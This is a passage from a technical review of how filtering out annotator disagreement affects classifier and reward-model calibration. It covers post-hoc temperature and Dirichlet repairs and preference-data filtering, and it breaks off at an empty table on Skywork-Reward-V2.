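Li and Michael think the agreement filter is a likely cause, but they acknowledge alternatives. The ANLI-only model was tested on unfamiliar material, because the test pairs came from SNLI and MultiNLI. However, a change of domain would normally lower accuracy too, and accuracy didn't fall, which weakens this explanation. Size could also matter, since the ordinary training set was almost six times as large as ANLI. And ANLI's writers may have chosen clear cases from the start, because someone trying to fool a model has a reason to pick a mistake that nobody will dispute. One expert who reviewed ANLI judged that only about 5% of its examples could reasonably have more than one label, though one person may miss disagreement that a crowd would show.

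About 85% of the combined training set was ordinary data, so all of these explanations predict that it would behave like ordinary data. Its success doesn't show which explanation is right or how few ordinary examples would be enough.

### Studies that measured accuracy

Older studies isolated the effect of filtering better, because they compared a filtered dataset with the original. Jamison and Gurevych (2015), in *Noise or additional information?*, did this for five language tasks, with a mild and a strict agreement threshold for most. For bias and sadness, the scores below are correlations with the average human rating. For the other tasks, they are F1, which combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect F1 is 1.

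| Task | All examples | Mild filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias in blog sentences | 0.236 | 0.231 | 0.140 |
| Word stemming | 0.797 | 0.796 | not tested |
| Textual entailment | 0.513 | 0.543 | 0.499 |
| Parts of speech in tweets | 0.790 | 0.810 | 0.771 |
| Sadness of headlines | 0.446 | 0.453 | 0.326 |

Jamison and Gurevych report a significant benefit from mild filtering on four of the five tasks. For political bias, the benefit appeared only on the most disputed test sentences, where the correlation rose from 0.144 to 0.210. Removing disputed examples from training can improve a classifier's performance on disputed test examples because a majority label from a divided panel is often close to random. The researchers chose some of the mild thresholds because they worked well on disputed examples, which slightly inflates those results.

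Strict filtering did worse than no filtering on all four tasks where Jamison and Gurevych tried it. It kept only about a quarter of the 800 entailment pairs and half of the 100 headlines, and they attribute the worse results to the shortage of training data.

Soft labels brought no systematic gain in this study, unlike in most of the later experiments with neural networks. The type of classifier may explain some of this. Several of the tasks used support vector machines, and a standard support vector machine minimizes its loss on a 60/40 example by predicting the 60% label outright, so it makes little use of the information in the split.

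Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, controlled the number of examples more carefully. They collected five judgments of offensiveness for each of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the US election and Black Lives Matter. From these they built training sets of 900 tweets at each level of agreement, balanced by topic and label, and fine-tuned BERT on the majority labels.

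| Votes on the training tweets | Training tweets | F1, all test tweets | F1, test tweets with 3–2 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 900 | 0.746 | 0.552 |
| 4–1 | 900 | 0.734 | not reported |
| 3–2 | 900 | 0.639 | 0.567 |
| 5–0 and 4–1 | 1,800 | 0.755 | 0.574 |
| 5–0 and 3–2 | 1,800 | 0.723 | not reported |
| All three | 2,700 | 0.745 | not reported |

Adding the mildly disputed 4–1 tweets to the unanimous ones raised F1 on the most disputed test tweets from 0.552 to 0.574. It also doubled the training set, so the gain may have come from having more data of any kind. The result for the 3–2 tweets is easier to interpret, because adding them to the unanimous tweets lowered F1 even though it also doubled the training set.

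The labels of the 3–2 tweets weren't random, however. When the researchers replaced them with coin flips, F1 for training on those tweets alone fell from 0.639 to 0.505. Leonardelli and colleagues conclude that removing such tweets is the wrong strategy, but their table seems to conflict with this if the goal is a high F1. A fairer reading is that 3–2 tweets do harm when they carry a hard label. A larger panel often overturns such labels, as in ChaosNLI. The study didn't try soft labels, so the harm could come from the labels rather than the tweets.

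In *A Petri Dish for Histopathology Image Analysis*, Wei, Suriawinata and colleagues (2021) had seven pathologists classify 3,152 images of colon polyps as benign or precancerous, creating a dataset called MHIST. They trained ResNet-18 networks on subsets with different levels of agreement and tested each network on the same 977 images, which they did not filter by agreement. They measured AUC, the chance that a network gives a random precancerous image a higher score than a random benign one.

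| Votes on the training images | AUC |
|---|---|
| All images | 84.5% |
| Without the 4–3 images | 85.1% |
| 7–0 and 6–1 only | 84.6% |
| 6–1 only | 83.1% |
| 7–0 only | 79.9% |

Dropping the hardest images did not lower the network's score, but keeping only the unanimous ones lowered it by almost five points. Wei and colleagues didn't control for the number of images, but other figures in the paper allow a rough correction. The pathologists agreed with one another 72.9% of the time and with the majority 83.2% of the time, which implies that about a third of the images were unanimous, or about 740 of the 2,175 in the training set. The same network scored 79.3% when trained on 800 randomly chosen images, half from each class. The smaller training set therefore probably explains most of the loss from keeping only unanimous images.

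Surprisingly, the network trained on the 6–1 images was three points better than the one trained on the unanimous images, even though, by the same arithmetic, there were slightly fewer 6–1 images. A network may learn more about where the boundary lies from mildly disputed images than from images everyone finds obvious.

None of these results is direct evidence about calibration. AUC, for example, depends only on the order of the scores. If requiring unanimity among seven pathologists multiplied every log-odds by seven, as it would in the simplest model with independent votes, the probabilities would become far too extreme but the AUC wouldn't change.

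### Newer tests that measure confidence

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), a small experiment, measured how filtering affects confidence, although the agreement was among one model's repeated answers to a question, not between people. It tried to teach Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, to state how sure it was of its answers, using training targets based on how consistent its repeated answers were.

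The planned version filtered out low-confidence items, leaving 1,107 for training, the vast majority with a target of 95%. After training, the model still stated uniformly high confidence. When it was trained on 2,000 items without the filter, its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones on new questions.

The unfiltered run also had almost twice as many items, but size is unlikely to explain its success. When the researchers shuffled the confidence targets among the same 2,000 items, the model's confidence again failed to separate right answers from wrong ones. The successful run was unplanned, added after the pre-registered one failed, and used one small model, so the result needs to be replicated. The earlier failure makes sense because a model trained with "95%" as the target on nearly every item can learn to output "95%" regardless of the question.

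*SupportCal* (2026) tests removal at a later stage, while fitting a temperature to a finished language model. It compares the model with the version from before its final round of training. An agreement-based approach fits the temperature only on questions where the two versions choose the same option. Across a pool of models, this typically excludes 29% of the questions in a medical exam set and 47% in a mathematics set.

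When the researchers gradually put the excluded questions back, ECE fell until about half of them were back, then rose. When they gave each question its own weight, ECE kept falling until all the questions were back. Both results are evidence against dropping every disputed question, but the first also shows that restoring them all with equal weight isn't ideal. The method uses no correct answers, so its information may be least reliable on the questions where the two versions disagree.

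*SCALE* (2026) measured ECE on the MHIST images that divided the pathologists, but it softened labels rather than removing images. Ordinary label smoothing lowered ECE by 20.8%. Smoothing more where pathologists were estimated to disagree lowered it by 29.2%, which was 83% of the gain from using the seven pathologists' actual votes. So keeping the disputed images and marking them as uncertain improves calibration on this dataset, but whether dropping them would worsen it remains untested.

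### The case for filtering

People who filter usually want to remove annotation errors, and low agreement is an easily measured sign of them, though how good a sign depends on the task. *AdaptEvo* (2026) reports a training set of 3,395 examples with four human labels each, where a language model, Kimi-K3, judged whether the final label and its written rationale were well supported. It rated 27% of the unanimous examples as ambiguous or unsupported and 43% of the disputed examples as supported, so a unanimity filter would have kept 718 examples rated doubtful and removed 303 rated supported. These ratings suggest that agreement is only loosely related to correctness, but the 27% isn't an error rate, because the judge can be wrong and a correct label can have a weak rationale.

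Agreement between automated judges is an even weaker sign that a label is correct, because the judges tend to share mistakes. Hossain and colleagues propose a filter that discounts agreement between judges whose errors are correlated and ranks examples by the remaining agreement. However, filtering with automated judges doesn't always select easy cases. *PADMÉ* (2026) reports that filtering with two automated judges barely changed how confident people felt about the remaining comparisons, though the judges removed too few comparisons for a small difference to show.

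Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024) argue in *Ambiguous Annotations* that filtering also saves money in pedestrian detection, where training one model took about four days. They scored every figure in a set of street scenes for ambiguity, using a model's estimate of how annotators would answer when asked whether it was a human being. They then removed figures scoring 0.65 or more, which with ten definite answers means a split of 6–4 or closer.

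The detector trained on the remaining figures raised fewer false alarms and had a higher F1 score. It also missed slightly more people, especially those partly hidden behind something. The filter had removed a disproportionate share of these people because they are hard to identify. The detector trained on all the data did better on the test set with heavily hidden pedestrians. Schwirten and colleagues recommend inspecting what a filter would remove before using it.

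A third argument concerns evaluation. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) describes discarding ambiguous items as the simplest way to get a test set with reliable answers. It adds that such a test can still cover ambiguous language. For example, a multiple-choice question might have one debatable answer and others that are plainly wrong, and any competent model should choose the debatable one. It also describes an alternative in which models predict the distribution of labels.

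A filtered test set is reasonable for comparing how well models find the agreed answer, but it overstates how well they will do elsewhere. Leonardelli and colleagues collected new votes on 1,173 tweets from the test set of OffensEval, a competition in detecting offensive language, and at least four of five annotators agreed on over 90% of them. The competing systems had an average F1 of 0.915 on the unanimous tweets and 0.656 on those with 3–2 votes. A filtered test set would also hide most of the overconfidence that filtered training is expected to cause.

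On this evidence, dropping the most evenly split examples often leaves accuracy about the same or improves it slightly, at least compared with giving them a hard majority label. Keeping only unanimous examples usually lowers accuracy. Neither finding supports filtering for someone who needs reliable probabilities.

### Removing annotators instead of examples

Dataset builders often remove annotators as well as examples, to exclude spammers who click through a task without reading it. This can narrow the range of annotators before anyone filters the examples. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common methods that score annotators by their answers and drop the lowest scorers. They used two datasets in which other checks had already identified the spammers. These were DICES-350, in which 123 people (19 of them spammers) rated the safety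 of 350 items, and a survey of 207 crowdworkers (40 of them spammers).

The methods often removed honest people who disagreed with the rest. On the survey, no method classified annotators more accurately than keeping everyone. On DICES-350, two of the three did, and they were most accurate when they removed only 2% to 4% of the annotators. When more than about 5% were removed, the average labels moved away from those of the honest annotators under every method, and the spread of opinion generally shrank. A 5% limit would remove six people from DICES-350, so even a perfect choice would catch fewer than a third of the spammers.

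These methods largely assume that spammers answer at random. Most real spammers were statistically indistinguishable from honest annotators, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Simple agreement scores favor that pattern. Suppose that for each item in a set, 70% of honest annotators would say "no". A spammer who always clicks "no" would agree with a random honest annotator 70% of the time, while two honest annotators would agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so filtering on agreement would drop the honest annotators first.

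Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and found only these two usable, because most dataset builders don't keep spammers' answers. Even the known spammers were identified only through other people's checks. Fleisig and colleagues suggest using evidence other than the labels to identify spammers, such as the time someone spent or test questions with known answers, as the builders of ChaosNLI did.

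### Examples a model wavers on

One well-known result seems to show that ambiguous examples are the most valuable part of a dataset. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa on only the third of a dataset that they call ambiguous. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a sentence refers to, accuracy was 78.7% with the ambiguous third, 73.3% with a random third and 79.7% with the full set. On a related test from another source, accuracy was 87.6% with the ambiguous third and 86.0% with the full set.

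But "ambiguous" in this study describes the model's behavior, not the annotators'. After each pass through the data, the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to the correct label. The average of these probabilities is the example's confidence, much as Anand and colleagues define it, and their standard deviation is its variability. Ambiguous examples are those with high variability.

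Suppose the probabilities for one example are 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9. Its confidence is 0.55 and its variability is 0.30, so it counts as ambiguous. Another example has a probability of 0.55 every time, which gives the same confidence but a variability of 0. A well-calibrated model should give a steady 0.55 to a sentence on which people split 55/45, so a thoroughly disputed example can have no variability. Variability can also be high for a perfectly clear example while the model is still learning it.

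Swayamdipta and colleagues compared the model's confidence and variability with the human votes on SNLI. Low confidence went with human disagreement, but once confidence was known, variability revealed little more about disagreement. On some subjective tasks, variability and disagreement overlap more. *SQuARe* (2023), which introduced a dataset of sensitive questions and acceptable answers, found that its classifier wavered mostly where people disagreed, and kept only unanimous items when selecting examples that were hard only for the model. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) compared such measures across 29 models and three datasets and found that they correlate, but the relationship is not linear and does not always run in the same direction.

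This matters for filtering because many cleaning tools flag examples on which a model has low confidence. In the cartography study, a simple detector flagged examples this way, and two of the researchers relabeled a sample. About 67% of the flagged WinoGrande examples and 76% of the flagged SNLI examples were either mislabeled or ambiguous, compared with 13% and 4% of the others. The detector is good at finding problematic examples, but it doesn't separate mistakes from real disagreement. Anand and colleagues also trained a model to predict individual annotators' labels, and it gave some dissenting labels a probability above 90%. A model trained on one label per post had low confidence on the same posts, so a cleaning tool might have removed them as errors.

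### The comparison nobody has run

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained the same model on one dataset with and without its disputed examples, kept the number of examples equal, and measured calibration against human votes on unfiltered data. Li and Michael measured calibration but compared different datasets. The studies that filtered a single dataset measured accuracy. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) measures calibration on three datasets with individual annotators' labels, but it varies the training targets and the corrections after training, without removing any examples. Kohli notes that a 2025 comparison of 14 training methods on six datasets didn't study calibration.

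A control for dataset size is easy to add. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) pairs every filter with a run that removes the same number of examples at random. Its filters use a model's predictions instead of annotators' agreement, but the design would work unchanged for filters based on agreement.

A good experiment would also separate two ways filtering might cause overconfidence: by making the labels one-sided and by removing disputed examples. Researchers could split each example's annotators into two panels and use the first to decide which examples are unanimous. One model would train on those examples with the first panel's labels, and a second on the same examples with votes drawn from the second panel. Any difference in confidence between them would come from the one-sided labels. A third model would train on an equally large random sample, also with votes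 from the second panel. Comparing it with the second model would measure the effect of the missing examples. CIFAR-10H has enough votes per picture for both panels and a third group of annotators to score the results.

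## Can calibration be repaired after training?

There is good evidence that a simple adjustment to a finished model can correct ordinary overconfidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which established temperature scaling as a standard repair, found it the simplest method tested and often the most effective. If such a repair restores calibration, dataset builders can discard votes before training, using majority labels or only agreed examples, with little harm. But a temperature has to be fitted to labels, and when people disagree, the choice of labels determines how much confidence the repair removes.

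### One model, two temperatures

Suppose a model classifies comments as rude or not rude, always with 95% confidence. People all agree on half of the comments and split 60/40 on each comment in the other half. The model picks the majority answer on 90% of the comments in each half.

A confidence of 95% corresponds to log-odds of 2.94. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by whatever temperature gives the lowest cross-entropy on a held-out calibration set. If the calibration set has majority labels, the model is right 90% of the time, so the best temperature is 1.34, which lowers its confidence to 90%. If the calibration set has individual votes, the model's answer matches 90% of the votes on the agreed comments but only 58% on the disputed ones (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). The average is 74%, so the best temperature is 2.81.

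The temperature fitted to majority labels leaves the model overconfident by 16 percentage points, compared with how often a random annotator agrees with it. When the model picks the popular answer on a disputed comment, that answer is scored as fully correct under the majority label, so more confidence would always lower the loss. Scoring against individual votes also includes the 40% of annotators who disagreed.

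Tao and colleagues prove that a temperature fitted to majority labels is too low whenever the model gives the popular answer on disputed examples more probability than its share of the votes. Using that temperature can even leave the model worse calibrated than before. In a simulation with two clear groups of points and one group on which annotators split 70/30, the fitted temperature was 0.62, which raises confidence because it is below 1. ECE fell from 0.033 to 0.011 against the majority label but rose from 0.063 to 0.096 against a random annotator.

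Something similar can happen with real text. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026), fitting a temperature to the proposed method's predictions cut ECE from 0.193 to 0.079 but moved them further from the annotators' votes. The same adjustment moved the predictions of simpler models trained on soft labels closer to the votes, so the harm isn't inevitable.

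### Fitting the repair to votes

Tao and colleagues tested repairs on CIFAR-10H, ChaosNLI and two sets of skin images, with two models for each. They used temperature scaling and a Dirichlet map, which calculates each label's new score as a weighted sum of all the old scores plus a constant. The map has 12 fitted numbers for three labels and 110 for ten. Unlike temperature scaling, it can move probability between specific labels, for example from "entailment" to "neutral".

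The table shows ECE against a random annotator, multiplied by 100, for the two datasets with real votes.

| Repair | CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10H, ViT | ChaosNLI, RoBERTa | ChaosNLI, DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.97 | 4.99 | 27.79 | 35.97 |
| Temperature, majority labels | 4.29 | 4.48 | 10.55 | 11.63 |
| Dirichlet map, majority labels | 4.46 | 4.70 | 11.55 | 12.69 |
| Temperature, all votes | 1.51 | 0.85 | 3.22 | 3.45 |
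| Temperature, one vote per example | 1.45 | 0.81 | 2.82 | 3.20 |
| Dirichlet map, all votes | 1.25 | 0.72 | 2.57 | 3.19 |
| Temperature, smoothed majority labels | 1.57 | 2.37 | 4.16 | 2.65 |

Changing the labels helped far more than changing the method. With majority labels, the Dirichlet map did slightly worse than a single temperature. So did a method that chooses a different temperature for each example, in all eight combinations of model and dataset. With annotators' votes as labels instead, a single temperature removed most of the remaining error.

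On CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI, the Dirichlet map fitted to votes reduced ECE by 71% to 84% compared with a majority-label temperature. On the skin images, the reduction ranged from 55% to 87%, but Tao and colleagues had to simulate the dermatologists' votes. They drew the votes from a table of how often doctors confuse each pair of conditions, so every melanoma had the same expected split whether it looked typical or not. Real disagreement varies from image to image, which makes it harder to match.

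### One vote per example, or none

Fitting the temperature to a single random vote per calibration example worked about as well as fitting it to the full set of votes, with a difference in ECE of at most about 0.006 in any of the eight combinations. A single vote is weak evidence about one picture, but the temperature is one number fitted to thousands of pictures, so the sampling errors average out. On CIFAR-10H, about 250 calibration pictures were enough for a stable result.

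This makes the repair cheap, since a dataset with one annotator per example is already suitable if the annotators were assigned at random. A dataset that keeps only the majority label from five votes is unsuitable, even though it cost five times as much.

Tao and colleagues also propose a repair that needs only majority labels. It takes the gap between the model's average confidence in the majority label and 100%, spreads it equally over all the labels, and fits a temperature to the resulting targets. With an average confidence of 80% and ten labels, the target is 82% for the majority label and 2% for each of the others. This reduced ECE by between 9% and 77% without any annotator data, and by at least 47% on the datasets with real votes.

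However, the method never measures disagreement. It works when the model's own uncertainty happens to be about as large as the annotators' disagreement. On the skin dataset where the reduction was only 9%, it chose a temperature of 3.98, but the model needed 2.68 according to the simulated votes. Smoothing by a fixed 10% was even less reliable. It raised ECE for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10H from 0.039 to 0.074, because people disagree about those pictures by less than 10%.

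### Is temperature scaling enough?

The experiments in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* mostly agree with these results, although its title seems to contradict them. The study tested three sizes of image network on CIFAR-10H and three language models on each half of ChaosNLI. For each case, it fitted one temperature to hard labels and another to the annotators' votes, then compared their Brier scores, measured against the votes. The one fitted to votes had a lower Brier score in all nine cases, by 0.002 to 0.134, with an average difference of 0.003 for images and 0.079 for text.

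The study therefore finds a temperature fitted to hard labels inadequate and proposes a different temperature, which it says requires no change to the model or its training. Isotonic regression, which uses a flexible rising curve instead of a single number, showed the same gap between hard labels and votes in all nine cases.

The large gap for text probably has another cause. The study fitted the hard-label temperature on a separate validation set and the vote-fitted one on half of the ChaosNLI pairs. For DistilBERT on one half of ChaosNLI, the hard-label temperature gave an ECE of 0.241 even against the majority label, compared with 0.041 for the vote-fitted one. A temperature suited to those pairs' majority labels should give a smaller error, so some of the gap seems to come from calibrating on ordinary pairs and testing on disputed ones. When Tao and colleagues fitted both temperatures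 on ChaosNLI pairs, the Brier scores differed by only about 0.02, although they used different models.

Fitting the temperature to annotators' votes lowered BERT-large's Brier score on the other half of ChaosNLI from 0.318 to 0.265, which left most of the error in place. The model picked the majority label only 53% of the time, and changing the temperature does not change which label it picks.

### Repair compared with retraining

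*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* presents the strongest case that repairing calibration makes retraining unnecessary. Its main dataset consists of Instagram comments that at least three of five annotators considered cyberbullying. Annotators rated the severity as mild, moderate or severe. All five chose the same level for only 4.1% of the 9,553 comments in the main analysis, so a unanimity filter would have removed about 96% of them.

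The researchers trained DeBERTa on majority labels, applied various repairs to it, and compared the results with an otherwise identical model trained on soft labels. They scored each version by its Brier score against the votes. Five votes are only a sample of opinion, so even a model that predicted the true split for every comment would score about 0.069. The last column shows how much of the gap from 0.294 to 0.069 each version closed.

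| Version | Brier score | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels, no repair | 0.294 | 0% |
| Majority labels, temperature fitted to majority labels | 0.182 | 50% |
| Majority labels, map fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| Majority labels, temperature fitted to votes | 0.161 | 59% |
| Soft labels, no repair | 0.155 | 62% |
| Majority labels, map fitted to votes | 0.144 | 67% |
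| Soft labels, map fitted to votes | 0.137 | 70% |

The map is a Dirichlet map with 12 parameters, like the one Tao and colleagues used. Fitting it to votes made the majority-label model better than a soft-label model without repair. Retraining on soft labels before applying the map added only another 0.007, though this gain appeared with all five random seeds. The map also needed few votes, scoring 0.146 whether fitted to one label per comment or to all five.

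The researchers repeated the comparison on two other datasets, one about irony and one about the severity of abuse in conversations with chatbots.

| Dataset | Temperature, majority labels | Map, votes | Training on soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberbullying severity | 50% | 67% | 70% |
| Irony | 63% | 63% | 67% |
| Abuse severity | 27% | 22% | 32% |

The map achieved most of the benefit of soft-label training on all three datasets, but it beat plain temperature scaling only on the first. On the abuse data, it did worse than temperature scaling, and even soft-label training achieved only a third of the possible improvement.

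A majority-label temperature looks much better here than in the results from Tao and colleagues, mainly because the two studies emphasize different measures. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10H, that temperature achieved about three quarters of the Dirichlet map's improvement in Brier score but less than a fifth of its improvement in ECE. The Brier score squares each error, so it improves mostly when a model's confidence in its worst mistakes falls. ECE is also sensitive to a small excess of confidence spread over many examples.

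An older comparison was less favorable to repair. Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Capturing Label Distribution*, adjusted RoBERTa's temperature until its predictions had the same average entropy as the votes in ChaosNLI. They also tried replacing 10,000 training examples that had one label each with 1,000 that had ten each, which keeps the number of annotations the same.

| Version | KL from votes, SNLI pairs | KL from votes, MultiNLI pairs |
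|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.548 | 0.799 |
| Temperature | 0.281 | 0.324 |
| Training on some examples with ten labels | 0.203 | 0.179 |

The temperature roughly halved the divergence, and training on multiple votes reduced it by a further 28% and 45%. Some of that further reduction came from better answers, since accuracy against the 100-vote majority rose from 60% to 69% on the MultiNLI pairs. The added examples also came from ChaosNLI itself, so the model had the advantage of training on the same kind of disputed pairs as those in the test. An agreement filter removes such pairs from the training data.

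### Finding the disputed examples

Scaling with a single temperature never changes the order of the labels within an example. In a task with two labels, it also keeps the examples in the same order of confidence. In the rude-comments example, fitting the temperature to annotators' votes lowers confidence to 74% on every comment. ECE against a random annotator is then 0, but the model is underconfident on the high-agreement comments, where its answer matches 90% of votes, and overconfident on the disputed ones, where it matches 58%.

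Zhang and colleagues found that softening a model's predictions on ChaosNLI left it without any confident answers, although people agreed on many of the sentence pairs. *Distributed NLI* (2021) examined the ten ambiguous pairs that a model predicted worst, and most of them were still among the worst ten after recalibration.

The Dirichlet map is more flexible, but it also uses only the model's existing scores. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* reports a Brier score of 0.154 for a simple lookup table that gives every comment the average split for its predicted severity. The table achieved 62% of the possible improvement with only three fixed distributions, so a good score on this dataset requires little knowledge of individual comments. The model's entropy was barely better than chance at identifying contested comments (AUC 0.54), and the map hardly helped. The predictions were worst on unanimous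 comments, with Brier scores above 0.3, compared with less than 0.1 on comments that split 3–2.

Soft-label training didn't solve this problem either. The correlation between the model's confidence and the annotators' disagreement was about 0.12 with either kind of training. Five votes measure disagreement poorly, which probably hides part of the relationship. On ChaosNLI, which has 100 votes per pair, soft labels improved the entropy correlation in Kohli's study, while label smoothing with a fitted temperature hardly changed it. Retraining can therefore teach a model something about which examples people dispute, at least when it has enough votes.

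Whether this matters depends on how the model is used. If a platform sends human moderators the 30% of comments its model is least sure of, the model classifies 77.0% of the rest correctly. Choosing the comments by the annotators' actual disagreement gave 75.0%, so the model's own confidence was good enough for that purpose. It is much less useful to a moderator who wants to know whether people would disagree about a particular comment.

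### When softening spreads doubt to the wrong labels

Temperature scaling can also assign probability to the wrong categories. Suppose half of all people call a blurry picture a cat and half call it a dog, and a network has memorized the hard label "cat". That label doesn't train the network to score "dog" above "ship". If the network scores the other nine categories equally, the best temperature for this picture gives "cat" 50% and each of the others 5.6%. The loss is 1.79, compared with 0.69 for an even split between cat and dog.

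Chidambaram and Ge (2023) prove a general version of this result in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*. They consider models that fit every training label with high confidence and whose scores change little near each training example. If the classes overlap, even a temperature chosen with full knowledge of the true probabilities leaves an error that grows with the amount of overlap and the number of classes. Training with a form of mixup can avoid this because it restricts the model's predictions between training examples.

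The proof concerns tasks with many classes, so it has little bearing on yes/no questions, where the remaining probability can only go to one other label. It also assumes that the model memorizes its training labels, which a briefly fine-tuned language model may not do. This may help explain why a single temperature worked so well in the experiments by Tao and colleagues.

Uma, Almanea and Poesio (2022), in *Scaling and Disagreements*, tried to get around the limits of a single temperature by having the network learn one for each example. The network learned these temperatures while it trained on soft labels, so the method is not a repair after training. It helped most on LabelMe, a set of photographs with overlapping categories, where accuracy rose from 85.0% to 86.3% and cross-entropy fell slightly. On ArMIS, a set of Arabic tweets that a liberal, a moderate and a conservative annotator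 judged for misogyny, accuracy fell from 77.8% to 76.8% and cross-entropy rose from 0.586 to 0.636.

Uma and colleagues argue that a network can detect when a photograph fits more than one category. A street with tall buildings fits two categories regardless of who looks at it, and the network learned to be less certain about such scenes. But disagreement about whether a tweet is misogynistic depends on the annotators' views, and the tweet contains no information about who will judge it.

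This is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. The method lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10H from 66.6% to 63.9%, even though blur is also visible in a picture. A network could also learn which topics divide liberals from conservatives, though perhaps not from the 674 training tweets here.

Even a perfect estimate of the overall split can hide disagreement between groups of annotators. On the irony dataset in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, men and women had different majority labels on 26% of items. The calibration map brought the model closer to both groups' votes, but the model remained closer to the men's. Soft-label training didn't narrow that gap.

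### Repairing a model trained on filtered data

Most of the models in these studies had disputed examples in their training data, even if each example carried only a hard label. Conflicting labels on similar comments make a model less confident on those comments, and a repair can use that difference. A model trained only on agreed examples may lack this signal. It could assign 99% confidence to both clear and disputed examples, and temperature scaling would then lower its confidence on both equally.

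*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* includes one partial test of a model without such training. The researchers asked two general language models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.6-27B, to rate the comments without training on the dataset. The map improved Qwen's Brier score from 0.342 to 0.149, close to the repaired DeBERTa's 0.144. This is encouraging, but the lookup table had done almost as well, at 0.154, and a general language model has read a great deal of text that people would disagree about.

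Li and Michael's results give some reason to doubt that calibration can be repaired after training. They trained a model on agreement-filtered pairs, and its uncertainty rose too little as annotators became more divided. Temperature scaling could raise its uncertainty overall, but not specifically on the pairs that warrant it.

The calibration set must also come from unfiltered data. If it contains only unanimous examples, fitting to votes gives the same temperature as fitting to majority labels. Anyone who plans to filter the training data should therefore set aside a random sample first and keep its votes. A few hundred examples with one randomly chosen vote each may be enough to fit a temperature. Checking whether the repair works on disputed examples, and not just on average, requires several votes per example.

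## Do reward models become overconfident when preference data is filtered for agreement?

In theory they do, for the same mathematical reason that classifiers do. A reward model scores a chatbot's responses, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. Most reward models learn from comparisons, in which a person or an AI judge reads two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. People often disagree about which is better, and many developers drop the pairs they disagree on. There is less evidence about how this filtering affects a reward model's confidence than about how it affects accuracy.

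### From votes to score gaps

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If response A has a score of r_A and response B has a score of r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

The gap between the scores is the log-odds of preferring A, so equal scores give 50%, and if 60% of people prefer A, the right gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Suppose a developer keeps such pairs only when three independent annotators agree. As with the comments that 60% of people call rude, about 77% of the remaining labels favor the majority's choice, here A. The gap that fits those labels is 1.22, three times as large as the right one.

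In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then trains a language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving away from its original behavior. If the penalty has weight β, ideal training multiplies the odds of giving A instead of B by e^(gap/β). With β = 0.5, a model that originally gives A and B equally often will give A 69% of the time if the gap is 0.41, and 92% of the time if it is 1.22.

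A developer can undo some of this inflation. If filtering triples every gap, tripling the penalty weight β gives the same result as before, much as dividing by k corrects a logistic regression trained on unanimous labels. Someone who picks β by trying several values may cancel the inflation without noticing it. But a single β can't correct gaps that filtering inflates unevenly. If the developer uses the reward model only to pick the best of several responses, the size of the gaps doesn't matter because the choice depends only on how the responses rank.

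### Where filtering enters preference data

Some dataset builders filter human comparisons by agreement. HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which three to five annotators rate each response from 1 to 5, originally left out examples with high disagreement and had about 10,000 pairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) restored the missing annotations in *Diverging Preferences*, bringing the total to about 12,000.

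Others filter by the strength of the preference. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) dropped pairs whose two responses had similar ratings. Dropping more near-ties made training faster and improved the reward model's evaluation results, even on a test set that excluded only exact ties. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) used only pairs with a large difference in score, with a threshold of 2.5 points for one dataset, although its aim was to make models less overconfident.

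Strength and agreement are related. In *PADMÉ*, three annotators agreed about twice as much on pairs where all three felt certain as on the rest (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.55 compared with 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement).

A common way to filter synthetic data is to keep a pair only when enough AI judges agree on the winner. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, provides some support for this. It had each of two language models compare every pair ten times, and human annotators agreed with one another more on the pairs where those 20 verdicts were more consistent.

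These filters can affect confidence differently. Suppose a developer measures preference strength with a separate model and drops the near-ties without looking at the labels. Where 85% of people prefer A, 85% of the remaining labels still favor A. The reward model loses examples of close calls, but the filter doesn't make the labels more one-sided than people's preferences. A filter that uses the votes themselves removes close calls and also makes the remaining labels too one-sided.

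### The agreement stage of Skywork-Reward-V2

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe one of the largest published filtering pipelines. They collected 40 million public preference pairs, almost all containing text written by language models, and trained eight reward models on a selection of 26 million.

In the first stage, human annotators checked pairs with help from search engines and language models, and AI judges labeled more pairs using the human decisions as examples. The annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded any pair where they couldn't determine a winner. Many pairs were extremely ambiguous. In some, the user had asked a vague question and both responses asked for clarification in slightly different words.

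The second stage needed no new human labels. Liu and colleagues used two reward models, a "gold" model trained only on human-verified pairs and the best model from the first stage. One filter kept a pair only if its existing label matched the gold model's prediction and either the best model's prediction or the AI judges' verdict. About 5 million pairs passed. They also tried keeping the rejected pairs with their labels reversed.

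They then asked people to judge samples of the kept and reversed pairs. The table shows how often people agreed with the filter's decision.

| Reward models used as the filter | Kept labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
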